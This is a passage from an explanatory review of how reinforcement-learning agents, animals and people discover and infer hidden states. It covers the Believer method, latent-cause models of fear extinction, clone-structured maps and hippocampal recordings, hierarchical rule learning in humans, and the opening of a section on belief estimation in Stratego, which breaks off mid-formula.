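Wang and colleagues use the hidden state differently. In their method, Believer, the true state trains only the agent's memory, and the agent learns its actions from reward. Believer has three phases:

1. It learns to compress the true state into a short code that helps predict rewards and future codes. A penalty on the code's information content pushes out anything that the current observation already shows.
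2. It trains a recurrent network to predict this code from the history. Since the history may leave several possibilities open, the network produces a set of random samples, so the agent again carries many candidates at once.
3. It trains a policy that receives the current observation and these samples. The policy never sees the true state.

The paper's main example has three boxes, one of which contains a reward of 1. Asking a sphinx reduces the total reward by 0.2 and reveals the right box for a single step. The best strategy is to ask, remember the answer and open that box, which earns 0.8, compared with an average of 0.33 for guessing.

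An agent that learns from reward alone tends to get stuck guessing. If it pays but hasn't yet learned to use the answer, it earns only 0.13, so it learns to stop paying. Paying becomes worthwhile only once the agent picks the right box more than 53% of the time after hearing the answer, and an agent that has stopped asking can't practise using the answer. When the sphinx was free, all the methods that Wang and colleagues tested found a nearly optimal strategy. At a fee of 0.2, only Believer did, though a method whose critic sees the true state during training made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask.

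Believer has an advantage because it doesn't need a reward to train its memory. Once the sphinx answers, the history determines the right box, so the network's prediction of the hidden state can improve at that step. When the policy starts learning, its input already contains the answer and keeps it until the agent reaches the box.

The short code was essential. When Wang and colleagues had the network predict the entire true state as an image instead, the method failed on the sphinx task. Most of the pixels are easy to predict without knowing which box is right, so the network could do well on its training task without learning that detail. Autoencoders have the same weakness in Block MDPs.

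Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains mathematically why methods that show the state only to the critic learn faster. This fits Gözel's finding that a critic with the full state avoids a badly distorted value function. Lambrechts also found that world models learn better summaries of the history if they predict extra information from the simulator. In Xiao's pilot, however, training the memory towards the correct belief lowered the return under stronger noise from 0.650 to 0.634, although that difference, too, is small compared with the variation between runs.

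Believer still depends on luck, because its first two phases learn from the experience of an agent that acts at random. The memory can learn what the sphinx's answer means only if that agent sometimes talks to the sphinx. This happens in a small room, but in the combination lock the agent would almost never get far enough, even with labels for the true states.

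## Animals in places that look alike

An animal sees a light, and then a lever appears. Pressing the lever earns a reward if the light was green, and leaving it alone earns one if the light was red. The lever looks the same both times, so the animal has to treat one sensation as two states. *Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) uses this task to show that an animal's states, like a program's, group histories that lead to the same actions. Unlike Believer, a rat has no simulator that reveals the true state during training, so it has to work out for itself which past events matter. Researchers can only infer its states from its behaviour or brain activity.

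### A fear that comes back

A rat that hears a tone followed by a foot-shock soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the rat stops freezing. Psychologists call this extinction, but it doesn't seem to erase the fear. Gershman and Niv (2010), in *Learning latent structure*, list three ways to bring the fear back almost in full. The experimenter can return the rat to the setting where it got the shocks (renewal), give it a shock without a tone (reinstatement), or wait 48 hours (spontaneous recovery).

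Plain reward learning doesn't predict this. It keeps one value for the tone and, like Q-learning, moves it part of the way towards each outcome, which is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. If each trial moves the value a fifth of the way, twenty shocks raise it from 0 to 0.99, and twenty tones without a shock bring it down to 0.01. The value is then almost what it was before the first shock, and nothing else is stored, so the rat should stay calm until shocks follow the tone again.

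Gershman and Niv suggest that the rat instead assumes a hidden cause behind both the tones and the shocks. Here the real hidden cause is the phase the experimenter has chosen. After 20 trials with a shock and 20 without, the rat should be almost certain of a shock if the shock phase is back and hardly expect one if extinction is still going on, rather than expect a shock half the time. On this account, extinction teaches the rat about a new cause without erasing what it learned about the old one.

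Renewal alone is weak evidence for this. A plain learner that keeps a separate value for each box would also show renewal, because what happens in box B doesn't change its value for box A. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* reports renewal in a simulated reinforcement learning agent whose maze had white light during training and blue light during extinction. But a rat's fear also returns in a third box that the rat has never seen, for which such a learner would have no stored fear. Fear can also return in the same box after a delay or a stray shock, when training and extinction looked the same.

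### Sorting trials by their cause

*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) turns the idea into a model. The rat sorts its trials into groups, one for each hidden cause, without knowing how many causes there are. After $t$ trials, and before looking at what happens on the next one, it gives each possible cause a probability:

$$P(k) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N_k}{t+c} & \text{if } k \text{ is an old cause} \\[2mm] \dfrac{c}{t+c} & \text{if } k \text{ is a new one} \end{cases}$$

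$N_k$ is the number of trials already in group $k$, and $c$ sets how readily the rat infers a new cause. Gershman and colleagues use $c = 0.1$. Each cause has its own probabilities for the shock, the tone and the box, which the rat estimates from the trials in that cause's group. For a new cause, all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose the rat has had 20 shocks in box A and now hears the tone without a shock in box B. Under the formula, the old cause is 200 times as probable as a new one before the details of this trial are considered. But the old cause has never produced a trial without a shock, or one in box B, so this trial is about 44 times as likely under a new cause as under the old one. That leaves the old cause about 4.5 times as probable. After five such trials, however, a single new cause behind all of them is about four times as probable as the old one, and after ten it is about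 260 times as probable.

After 50 extinction trials in box B, and assuming that the rat has sorted the two phases cleanly, the formulas give these predictions for the next tone:

| Where the rat hears the tone | Probability that the old cause is active | Expected probability of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Box A, where it got the shocks | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Box B, where extinction took place | 0.02 | 0.04 |
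| Box C, which is new | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Real rats show the same pattern, with fear returning in A and C but not in B.

A program can't try every way to sort 70 trials because there are far too many. Gershman and colleagues use a particle filter with 3,000 particles, each a complete sorting of every trial so far. The program therefore searches over possible sets of states in parallel, whereas an ordinary particle filter searches over positions within a known set. They chose a large number of particles for accuracy, and other approximations would give the same predictions, so the model's success is not evidence that a rat considers thousands of sortings.

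Setting $c$ to zero stops the model from inferring new causes, so it groups the extinction trials with the shocks and renewal disappears. Gershman and colleagues propose that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, has the same effect. The evidence for this is mixed. Rats with one kind of hippocampal damage fail to show renewal, as do rats younger than about 22 days, but two earlier studies that used other kinds of damage found normal renewal.

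### Removing the shocks slowly

If an abrupt change makes the rat infer a new cause, a gradual one might not, and extinction would then weaken what the rat first learned. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this with all phases in the same box. The rats first heard three tones with shocks. The next day they heard 24 tones. One group got no more shocks. The gradual group got shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, increasingly far apart. A reversed group also got five shocks, but increasingly close together. No group got a shock on the last nine tones.

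The table gives the percentage of time that the rats spent freezing during the tone, in two separate experiments:

| Group | End of extinction | A month later | End of extinction | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reversed | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

Fear returned least in the gradual group. Since the reversed group got just as many shocks, the order of the shocks must have made the difference. But the gradual group froze more than the no-shock group on the day after extinction, perhaps because its extinction was less complete.

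Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, got a similar result by halving the strength of the shocks from day to day. Giving the same shocks in a scrambled order or switching to the weakest shock at once didn't help. The groups were small, usually eight rats, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. When the rats changed boxes or waited three weeks between conditioning and extinction, gradual extinction worked worse than ordinary extinction. This result contradicts one recent model in which only surprises about the shock create new states, but it fits models in which a change of setting is also evidence for a new cause.

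The theory has other open problems. A test in people, *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* of conditioned responses, was inconclusive because the group given gradual extinction still showed those responses when extinction ended. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes a procedure that appears to erase the old memory, and the paper argues that hidden-cause models can't explain the effect.

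### Several copies of one observation

Sorting trials into groups doesn't capture how one place leads to another, which an animal needs to know if it lives among identical corridors. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model of how the hippocampus might learn a map of these connections. The model gives every observation a fixed number of copies, called clones. All clones of "red floor" produce the same observation and differ only in what comes before and after them. As the model learns the transition probabilities between clones, each clone of "red floor" comes to represent it in one context. HOMER addressed the opposite problem, in which one state has many observations.

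In a room of two by two tiles, two opposite corners are red, and the other two are blue and green. An agent walking clockwise sees red, blue, red, green, repeatedly. With one state per colour, it can predict red after blue or green, but after red it can only guess between blue and green. Now suppose red has two clones. Clone 1 happens to start with a 0.6 probability of leading to blue and 0.4 of leading to green, clone 2 starts with the reverse, and blue and green lead to either clone equally often.

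The learning procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which clone was active at each step and updating the transition probabilities to match. For example, one red tile comes after green and before blue. Green is equally likely to lead to either clone, but clone 1 is more likely than clone 2 to lead to blue, so the procedure estimates a 60% probability that clone 1 was active on this tile. For the other red tile, the estimate is 40%. The procedure then counts up the transitions, weighted by these estimates, and raises the probability that green leads to clone 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. In the next round, both the step into the tile and the step out of it make clone 1 more likely, and the estimate rises to $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2)$, or 69%.

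| Round | Clone 1's share of the red tile before blue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

After five rounds, each red tile has its own clone and the agent can predict every colour. If the starting probabilities had all been equal, no round would have changed anything, so the procedure needs a slightly uneven start.

In a larger room with several clones for every colour and a choice of moves, the neighbouring steps are uncertain too. Let $T(u,a,v)$ be the probability that an agent in clone $u$ takes action $a$ and arrives in clone $v$. Each round then works like this:

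1. A forward sweep computes how well each clone fits everything up to step $n$, using $f_{n+1}(v) = \sum_u f_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v)$.
2. A backward sweep computes how well each clone fits everything after step $n$, using $g_n(u) = \sum_v T(u,a_n,v)\,g_{n+1}(v)$. Both sums include only clones of the colours that the agent actually saw.
3. The procedure gives each transition from $u$ to $v$ at step $n$ a share of the credit proportional to $f_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v)\,g_{n+1}(v)$, with the shares at each step adding up to 1.
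4. It adds up these shares over the whole walk and rescales the totals for each clone $u$ so that they sum to 1. These are the new values of $T$.

George and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each total so that no transition becomes impossible. When further rounds bring no improvement, they switch to using only the most probable sequence of clones, which removes spare clones.

A walk of 50,000 steps with 20 clones per colour has $20^{50{,}000}$ possible sequences of clones. The two sweeps account for all of them because the sequences share parts, much like the trees in MC-AIXI-CTW. But the procedure keeps only one table of transitions at a time, so it can settle on a poor map.

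In George and colleagues' main test, the model learned the layout of a room with 48 places and only four colours. The agent took 50,000 random steps without being told what its actions meant or that the room was two-dimensional. The finished model used exactly 48 clones, connected like the places in the room. It also learned the layout of another room of the same size, where only the places near the walls looked distinctive. In a blank room of 9 by 11 places, it failed to distinguish a few places in the middle.

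None of this learning used rewards, so the agent can discover states before it has found any reward, which it couldn't do with Hutter's score. But the model has to predict everything the agent observes, even details that don't matter for any reward. It also needs observations to come from a limited set of symbols, so another program would first have to group camera images into symbols.

### Mice on a virtual track

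When routes through a maze share a stretch, some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire there only if the rat is on one particular route. George and colleagues' clones do the same. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, with recordings of thousands of cells made while mice learned which look-alike places to tell apart.

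Eleven mice ran on a ball while screens showed them a corridor 230 cm long. A pattern near the start indicated whether water was available in a near zone or a far one. The two types of trial were otherwise identical, so the mice had to remember the pattern, like an agent in a T-maze. Each corridor also had four similar grey stretches. The mice trained for an hour a day, averaging about nine sessions and 124 trials per session. The microscope recorded an average of 4,682 cells per mouse in each session, and Sun and colleagues could follow about 3,950 of them per mouse across the weeks of training.

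The researchers compared two places by correlating the cells' average activity in one with their activity in the other. A correlation of 1 means the patterns are the same, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. At first, the grey stretches had moderately similar patterns in most mice. By the third session, the patterns for stretches within a corridor were clearly different. The patterns for near and far trials took longer to separate. They usually diverged first in the stretch before the far zone and later in the one before the near zone. A plausible reason is that by the far stretch, the mouse has also found out whether the near zone gave water.

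Activity at the start and end of the corridor stayed similar on both types of trial. This fits Langdon and colleagues' definition of a state, because once the mouse has had its water, the type of trial no longer affects what it should do. The mice's behaviour changed along with the activity. They first licked everywhere, then mainly at the two zones, then learned to stop after getting water, and finally licked only at the correct zone.

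Sun and colleagues trained several models on sequences of symbols that represented the corridor:

| Model | Separate patterns for look-alike places at the end of training | Same order of separation as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Clone model | Yes | Yes |
| Simple recurrent network whose units compete | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| Simple recurrent network without competition | No | Not applicable |
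| LSTM and transformer | Only if training rewarded separation | Not applicable |

The LSTMs and transformers predicted the next symbol accurately even though their activity patterns for different places overlapped. A network's prediction depends on only part of its activity, so its activity in two places can differ in that part and be similar in the rest.

### How far the resemblance goes

A standard LSTM ends up with activity unlike that of the mice, so it describes these cells' behaviour poorly. A model that matches the mice is harder to interpret, because different learning rules can produce the same result. Three of the models ended with separate patterns, and only one of the three used expectation-maximisation.

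The order of separation is a stricter test, but it depends partly on how the researchers set up the clone model. The model receives one symbol at a time, while a mouse can see the reward zone and taste water at once. Sun and colleagues put the picture of the zone before the water. When they reversed these two symbols, the final map was the same, but the stretch before the near zone often separated first, unlike in most mice. The order also varied among the mice. The match between model and mice therefore supports the idea that the hippocampus learns hidden states from sequences, but it can't show that the brain uses the model's learning procedure.

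Recordings also can't show that a mouse uses these patterns to decide when to lick. The LSTMs did well without separate patterns, so the task doesn't require them. And the recorded cells were in CA1, a part of the hippocampus that gets most of its excitatory input from another part, CA3, where the separation may take place.

Sun and colleagues got more direct evidence that the activity reflects an inferred state by changing the track. With three trained mice, they sometimes lengthened the grey stretch before the near zone. On near trials, the cells for that stretch stayed active throughout. On far trials, the activity moved on to the pattern for the stretch before the far zone, although the mouse hadn't yet reached the near zone. When the near zone appeared, the activity switched back. The grey walls were the same on both types of trial, so the activity depended on where the mouse apparently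 thought it was.

Three mice also learned new indicator patterns in the same corridor. They needed about 147 trials for each new pair, compared with 483 for the original pair, and their activity elsewhere in the corridor stayed much the same. One would expect this if the mice had spent most of their original training finding the states. But they had also had weeks of practice at running and licking for water, which could explain some of the improvement.

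### Exploring mazes with repeated observations

A mouse on a straight track passes every place on every trial, and George and colleagues' agent could see its whole room by wandering at random. In a large maze, random wandering can take far too long, as it did in the combination lock. Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, solve this by using the unfinished map to decide where to go next. Their program, eFeX, repeats four steps:

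1. It learns a clone map from everything the agent has seen so far.
2. It uses the map to work out the most probable sequence of places on the agent's walk, then counts where each action led from each place.
3. It calculates how much the agent could learn by trying each action again in each place.
4. It treats this amount as a reward and computes a policy by dynamic programming, so that the agent will cross familiar areas to reach unfamiliar ones. The agent takes one step.

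The amount the agent can expect to learn from action $a$ in place $z$ is

$$u(z,a) = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the unknown list of probabilities for where the action leads, $H$ is entropy, and the averages run over all the lists that are still plausible. Suppose an action leads to one of two places, and at first every probability is equally plausible. Trying it once is worth 0.28 bits. After 50 arrivals at each place, the next result is just as unpredictable, but trying the action again is worth only 0.007 bits, because the agent already knows that the odds are about even. The formula therefore stops the agent from returning again and again to something that is merely random.

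Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first tested this on a chain of 50 places that all looked different. The correct direction key changed at random along the chain, so an agent that acted randomly or always repeated the same action didn't get far. In the median run, eFeX explored every transition in 11 episodes, while an earlier method called MAX took 18. The gap became much larger when they added a place where the outcome was always random.

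The next experiments used grids and mazes in which each observation occurred in about ten places on average. The program recovered the maps almost perfectly, while a random walker nearly stopped making progress in the more complicated mazes. In the hardest version, an agent that tried to leave the maze had a 10% chance of returning to its start. The random walker's exploration time grew exponentially with the size of the maze, while eFeX's grew almost in proportion to it.

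In the look-alike mazes, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared eFeX only with random walking, because most other exploration methods would treat all places with the same observation as one. They also set the number of clones to twice the true average, a figure that an agent in an unfamiliar maze wouldn't have. They report, however, that the results didn't depend much on such settings. The program learns the map but doesn't look for rewards. Once it has the map and its own location, finding a route to a goal is an ordinary planning problem.

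## People learning rules at several levels at once

People often face situations that all look different and have to work out which differences matter, whereas the mice had to tell apart places that looked the same. *Frontal cortex and the discovery of abstract action rules* (Badre, Kayser and D'Esposito, 2010) studied how people do this, using 18 pictures and three buttons.

Each picture showed one of three unfamiliar shapes, in one of three orientations, inside a box of one of two colours. Every picture had one correct button. A correct press earned five cents and triggered a high tone, while a wrong press triggered a buzz. Twenty people learned two sets of pictures in a brain scanner, with 360 trials per set, so they saw each picture 20 times.

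In the flat set, the correct buttons followed no pattern, so people had to learn the button for each picture separately. In the hierarchical set, the colour of the box determined which other feature mattered. The correct button depended only on the shape in a red box, for example, and only on the orientation in a blue box. Badre and colleagues call this a second-order rule, because it selects which simpler rules apply. The instructions were the same for both sets and didn't mention that there might be a pattern.

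The task tests state discovery. It needs no state estimation, because the picture shows everything that the best action depends on. There are about 682 billion ways to group 18 pictures, and the right grouping for the hierarchical set has six states, one for each of the three shapes in a red box and one for each of the three orientations in a blue box.

### What a second-order rule saves

Someone who learns the pictures one by one needs 18 rules. Someone who uses the second-order rule needs only eight: two that link a colour to a feature, three that link a shape to a button, and three that link an orientation to a button. When learning picture by picture, a learner who never repeats a wrong press makes one mistake per picture on average, or 18 in all. A learner who already knows what the colours mean makes only about six mistakes while learning the buttons for the three shapes and three orientations.

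With perfect memory, even the flat set would be easy, because two wrong presses leave only one possible button. But at the end of the flat set people were right only 58% of the time, compared with 84% in the hierarchical set and 33% for guessing. This suggests that memory limited them more than a lack of information did. Finding the states may also not be the only hard part, since the 18 states of the flat set were visible and people still learned them badly, although they may have lost some time looking for a pattern.

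The learning curves rose gradually in the flat set and in sudden steps in the hierarchical set. In the hierarchical set, some people learned all nine pictures of one colour earlier than the other pictures. Both results make sense if people found a rule and immediately applied it to pictures they hadn't yet learned.

### Activity in two brain regions

To benefit from the second-order rule, people have to look for it while they are still learning the simple rules. Mastering the individual pictures first and looking for a pattern afterwards would have been almost useless here, because a person who knows all 18 buttons no longer needs the rule.

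Badre and colleagues looked for signs of this in two neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex. Earlier experiments had linked the dorsal premotor cortex to simple rules, and a region just in front of it, prePMd, to second-order rules. Both regions were active during the first 120 trials of both sets, whereas prePMd should have been quiet at first if people started looking for patterns late. Activity in prePMd then fell in the flat set but not in the hierarchical one.

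People with more early activity in prePMd also gained more final accuracy from the second-order rule, with a correlation of 0.56. Early activity in the premotor cortex showed no significant correlation with this gain. These figures are rough because the study had only 20 people. The interpretation also depends on each region having a particular job. The review *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* reports that many imaging studies have linked more abstract rules to areas further forward in the frontal cortex. However, Badre, in *Cognitive Control Networks*, acknowledges that researchers still debate whether these regions form a hierarchy.

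### A network of linked loops

Frank and Badre (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, built a neural network to show how a brain could learn both kinds of rule from the same rewards. It contains several loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The cortex stores features of the picture, and the striatum acts as a set of gates. On each trial, the network works like this:

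1. A picture appears, and input gates let some of its features into the premotor layer and some into the prePMd layer. The picture then disappears.
2. The feature stored in prePMd influences a set of output gates on the premotor layer. If prePMd holds "red", for example, the gates might release the shape and hold back the orientation.
3. A motor loop chooses a button using only the released features.
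4. The reward, compared with what the network expected, produces a dopamine signal. A better result than expected strengthens the "Go" units that opened the gates, and a worse one strengthens the "NoGo" units that close them. The same signal trains the choice of button.

At first the gates open more or less at random. If colour reaches prePMd and the right feature gets through, the network earns more rewards, so that combination becomes more common. The output gates learn to release any shape when the box is red, so the network doesn't have to learn this separately for each shape.

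Frank and Badre trained 25 networks, then cut the link from prePMd to the output gates and trained them again. Without the link, the networks learned the hierarchical set more slowly, but the link made no difference in the flat set. In the flat set, activity in the prePMd layer fell after about 50 trials, as it did in people. No feature in that set reliably indicated which other feature mattered, so opening the prePMd gates led to worse results than expected, and the network learned to close them.

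The fall in activity is better evidence for the model than the early activity, because Frank and Badre gave the gates an initial bias towards opening for new pictures. This bias made the prePMd layer active from the start, whether or not there was a rule to find.

### Weighing ten hypotheses

The network is too complicated to fit to one person's choices, so Frank and Badre also wrote a statistical model. It combines ten "experts", each representing a different hypothesis about which features matter. Seven are flat, with one for each feature, one for each pair of features, and one for all three. The other three are hierarchical, and each uses a different feature to select which of the other two features to use.

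In the hierarchical set, most of these hypotheses are partly right. Someone who goes by shape alone can be right every time the box is red and a third of the time when it is blue, which makes two thirds overall. The same calculation gives the limits for the others:

| What the expert uses | Rules to learn | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 33% |
| Shape, or orientation | 3 | 67% |
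| Colour with either shape or orientation | 6 | 67% |
| Shape with orientation | 9 | 67% |
| All three features | 18 | 100% |
| Shape if red, orientation if blue | 8 | 100% |

Only two experts can get every picture right. Over 360 trials, the one that uses all three features has 20 trials to learn from for each of its cases. The hierarchical expert has 60 for each shape in a red box, so it becomes reliable much sooner.

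Each expert estimates how often each button earns a reward, given the features it uses. After a correct press, the experts that favoured that button gain credit and the others lose some. After a wrong press it is the other way round. The model turns each expert's average credit $\mu_e$ into a weight and mixes their predictions:

$$w_e = \frac{e^{\mu_e/\varphi}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j/\varphi}}, \qquad P(\text{button}) = \sum_e w_e\,P_e(\text{button})$$

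A small $\varphi$ gives nearly all the weight to the best expert. With $\varphi = 0.1$, two experts with credits of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 95% and 5%. The model does this separately for the flat and the hierarchical experts, then weighs the two groups against each other in the same way.

Testing every hypothesis at once requires a lot of memory. The features form 8 single cases, 21 pairs and 18 triples, so the model has to keep statistics on 47 cases to find a solution that needs only eight rules. People who could not remember 18 buttons are unlikely to have kept track of that many cases.

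Searching for second-order rules can also hurt performance when there are none. Among the ten people who learned the hierarchical set first, those who relied more on hierarchical hypotheses by the end of it, according to the model, tended to do worse in the flat set afterwards (correlation of -0.74). The sample was very small, and Badre and colleagues found that the order of the sets did not change average results. Still, the effect appeared within the first 50 trials of the flat set, which suggests that these people kept looking for the kind of rule that had worked before.

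### How many strategies people track

In those experiments the rules never changed within a set. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, studied people who had to notice when the rules changed and decide whether to reuse an old strategy or learn a new one. On each trial, 22 people saw one of three digits and pressed one of four buttons. The best button for that digit paid off 90% of the time and the others 10%. Every 36 to 54 trials, the best buttons changed without warning. In one session the new assignment of buttons to digits was always unfamiliar, while in the other the same three assignments kept returning. The current assignment was therefore a true hidden state.

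People recovered faster when old assignments of buttons to digits returned. Early on, a reward for one digit made them more likely to press the correct button for a different digit on the next trial. They must have been recalling whole assignments, since relearning one digit would not have helped with another.

Collins and Koechlin explain this with a model called PROBE. Like hidden-cause models of animal learning, it infers which situation the learner is in, but it monitors only a few strategies. For each one it computes a reliability, the probability that the strategy fits the present situation, and it allows that none may fit. It uses a strategy only if that strategy's reliability is above one half. If none is, it creates a new strategy by mixing ones from long-term memory and tries it out. The model keeps the new strategy if it becomes reliable before any old one does, and drops it if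 an old one recovers first.

Suppose three strategies have reliabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves a probability of 0.2 that none of them fits. PROBE creates a new strategy, even though the best existing one is at 0.4. A rival model that creates one only when "none fits" is the most likely explanation would stay with the old strategy. PROBE matched people's choices better than this rival, and better than a model with a fixed set of strategies and one with no strategies to switch between.

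The model fit best when it could track about three strategies (3.3 on average). Since the task had three recurring assignments, Collins and Koechlin checked whether the number reflected the design. The estimate was 3.4 both when they used only the sessions with new assignments and when they tested 30 other people with four recurring ones. With four, people did no better than if every assignment had been new. Collins and Koechlin conclude that people can monitor about three established strategies, plus a new one on trial. The estimate depends on the model, but the poor performance with four recurring assignments supports it independently.

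PROBE does a very limited kind of parallel search, comparing several strategies after every outcome but acting on and improving only one. When Collins and Koechlin let all the strategies learn and contribute to each choice, the model no longer explained why people did better with recurring assignments. About a third of people couldn't recall the recurring assignments afterwards and seemed to relearn them each time. In a second experiment, these people adapted faster than the others when an assignment was new.

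### Learning values at two levels

Eckstein and Collins (2020), in *Computational evidence for hierarchically structured reinforcement learning in humans*, asked whether ordinary reward learning could also handle the choice between strategies. People learned which of three items to give to each of four aliens, and the answers depended on the season. In their model, the learner first picks a strategy $k$ for the season $c$, then uses it to pick an action $a$ for the alien $s$. The reward $r$ updates both choices:

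$$Q(k \mid c) \leftarrow Q(k \mid c) + \alpha_k\,[\,r - Q(k \mid c)\,]$$
$$Q(a \mid s,k) \leftarrow Q(a \mid s,k) + \alpha_a\,[\,r - Q(a \mid s,k)\,]$$

They tested this model against a flat learner that treats every pair of season and alien as a separate state, and one that picks strategies by Bayesian inference rather than by value. In one phase, clouds hid the season. People's accuracy rose over the first four trials after each change of season, even though each trial showed a different alien. A flat learner can't improve until an alien comes back, so people were apparently working out which old strategy to use. They also preferred seasons that had given higher rewards and, in a new season without feedback, tended to use the strategy from the most rewarding one. The Bayesian model did not predict this, because it selects strategies only by how well they fit.

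Only the model with values at both levels reproduced all the main patterns. But some individual comparisons were close, such as the rise in accuracy under the clouds, which was only about twice as probable under this model as under the Bayesian one. Eckstein and Collins add that a Bayesian model that tracked values might do just as well.

*Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) gives more direct evidence of learning at two levels, from brain scans. In a gambling game, 28 people chose one of two casinos, then played two of that casino's four slot machines to reach a target score. The second machine's result also settled whether they had won at the casino. A player could get fewer points than expected from that machine and still win, so surprise about the points was independent of surprise about winning. Activity in the striatum reflected both surprises at the same moment.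 But the players already knew that there were two levels, so the study shows that the brain can learn at both, not that it discovers them in parallel.

### One hypothesis at a time?

Badre and colleagues averaged their imaging results over many trials. A person who looked for a simple rule on one trial and a second-order rule on the next would produce much the same averages as someone who looked for both at once.

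The statistical model's good fit to people's choices also doesn't show that anyone weighs ten hypotheses at once. Frank and Badre fitted the model to choices made by their neural network, which follows one hypothesis on any given trial, and it fitted them about as well as it fitted people's choices. A model that mixes two hypotheses with weights of 70% and 30% makes nearly the same predictions as a learner who uses one hypothesis on 70% of trials and the other on the rest. Frank and Badre regard the weights as estimates of what the learner is probably testing.

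Song, Baah and colleagues (2022), in *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, compared serial and parallel learning. In their game, 102 people built icons by choosing a colour, a shape and a texture, or leaving some of these to the computer. One, two or all three dimensions affected the chance of a reward, so there were 63 possible rules. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to people's choices. Random guessing among the 64 possible choices would give 0.016.

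| What the model tracks | Probability of people's choices |
|---|---|
| All the possible rules at once | 0.045 |
| A value for each of the nine features | 0.118 |
| One rule at a time, replaced at random | 0.160 |
| One rule at a time, replaced using feature values | 0.202 |

The best model combines both kinds of search. It tests one rule at a time while learning about all the features in the background, and uses what it has learned to choose the next rule. People relied more on testing single rules when they knew that only one dimension mattered, and more on feature values when they knew that all three did. Song and colleagues did not test a model that tracks two or three rules at once, and they note that letting people build their own icons may have encouraged them to test one idea at a time.

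Rats seem to test rules one by one too. Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, gave them a choice of two levers, with a light and a sound as possible cues. The correct lever depended on one of eight simple rules, such as "follow the light" or "alternate". The rats typically followed one rule for about 14 trials before trying another, and their performance jumped suddenly when they found the right one. The analysis assigned at most one rule to each stretch of trials, so it would have made even a parallel search look serial. But the rats also turned their heads towards a cue when they began to follow it, which is harder to attribute to the analysis. None of the eight rules was second-order, so the experiment can't show whether an animal would search at two levels at once.

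Eye movements, however, suggest that people don't test features one at a time. According to *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, people narrowed their attention to the relevant feature only after they had discovered the rule. One-at-a-time testing should have narrowed it earlier. But looking at several features doesn't prove that a person is testing several rules.

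A mixed account fits most of these results. People may learn about simple and second-order rules from the same outcome but use only one combination of them to choose a button. Frank and Badre's network works this way. Its loops hold parts of a single hypothesis, whereas each chain in parallel tempering holds a complete one. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (Ramadan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people break decisions into levels because they can process so little in parallel. In that study, artificial networks behaved like people only when they had this limit and two others.

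Better evidence would come from checking what people learn about a rule before they start using it. Suppose someone in the hierarchical set is choosing buttons by shape alone. The blue boxes still provide evidence about orientation, and an experimenter could vary how much of it appears before the person changes strategy. More of this evidence should make people more accurate as soon as they switch if they track both possibilities, but should make no difference if they consider one hypothesis at a time. Brain recordings could test the same idea if they were precise enough to show, on single trials, whether an outcome changes activity for a rule the person isn't using.

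## Stratego: sampling the opponent's hidden pieces

In the experiments on rule learning, people could see everything and had to discover which features mattered. A Stratego player can't see what the opponent's pieces are, but the rules already define every possible state of the game, so the player only has to estimate which one is the current state.

Stratego is a two-player board wargame. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 types on the four nearest rows. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal theirs and the weaker one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. Bombs and the Flag can't move. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it beats the top-ranked Marshal if the Spy attacks. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. Until a battle reveals an enemy piece, a player sees where it stands but not what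 it is.

### Too many arrangements to list

In Texas hold'em poker, a player holds two of 52 cards, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A poker program can track the probability of every hand that each player might hold, update these probabilities after every bet, and work out what to do with each hand. It has to plan even for hands it doesn't hold. If it bet only on strong hands, opponents could infer from a bet that its hand was strong, so it has to consider all its possible hands together to decide how often to bluff.

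Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this approach takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In Stratego, one player's pieces have about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ possible arrangements. A computer that updated the probabilities of a billion arrangements per second would need over three million times the age of the universe to update them all once.

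### The opponent decides what the evidence means

Even a computer that could list every arrangement would face a second problem. Let $x$ be an arrangement of the opponent's pieces, $p(x)$ the probability that the opponent chose it at the start, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, x)$ the probability that an opponent with those pieces would make move $a_t$ after history $h_t$. The belief is then

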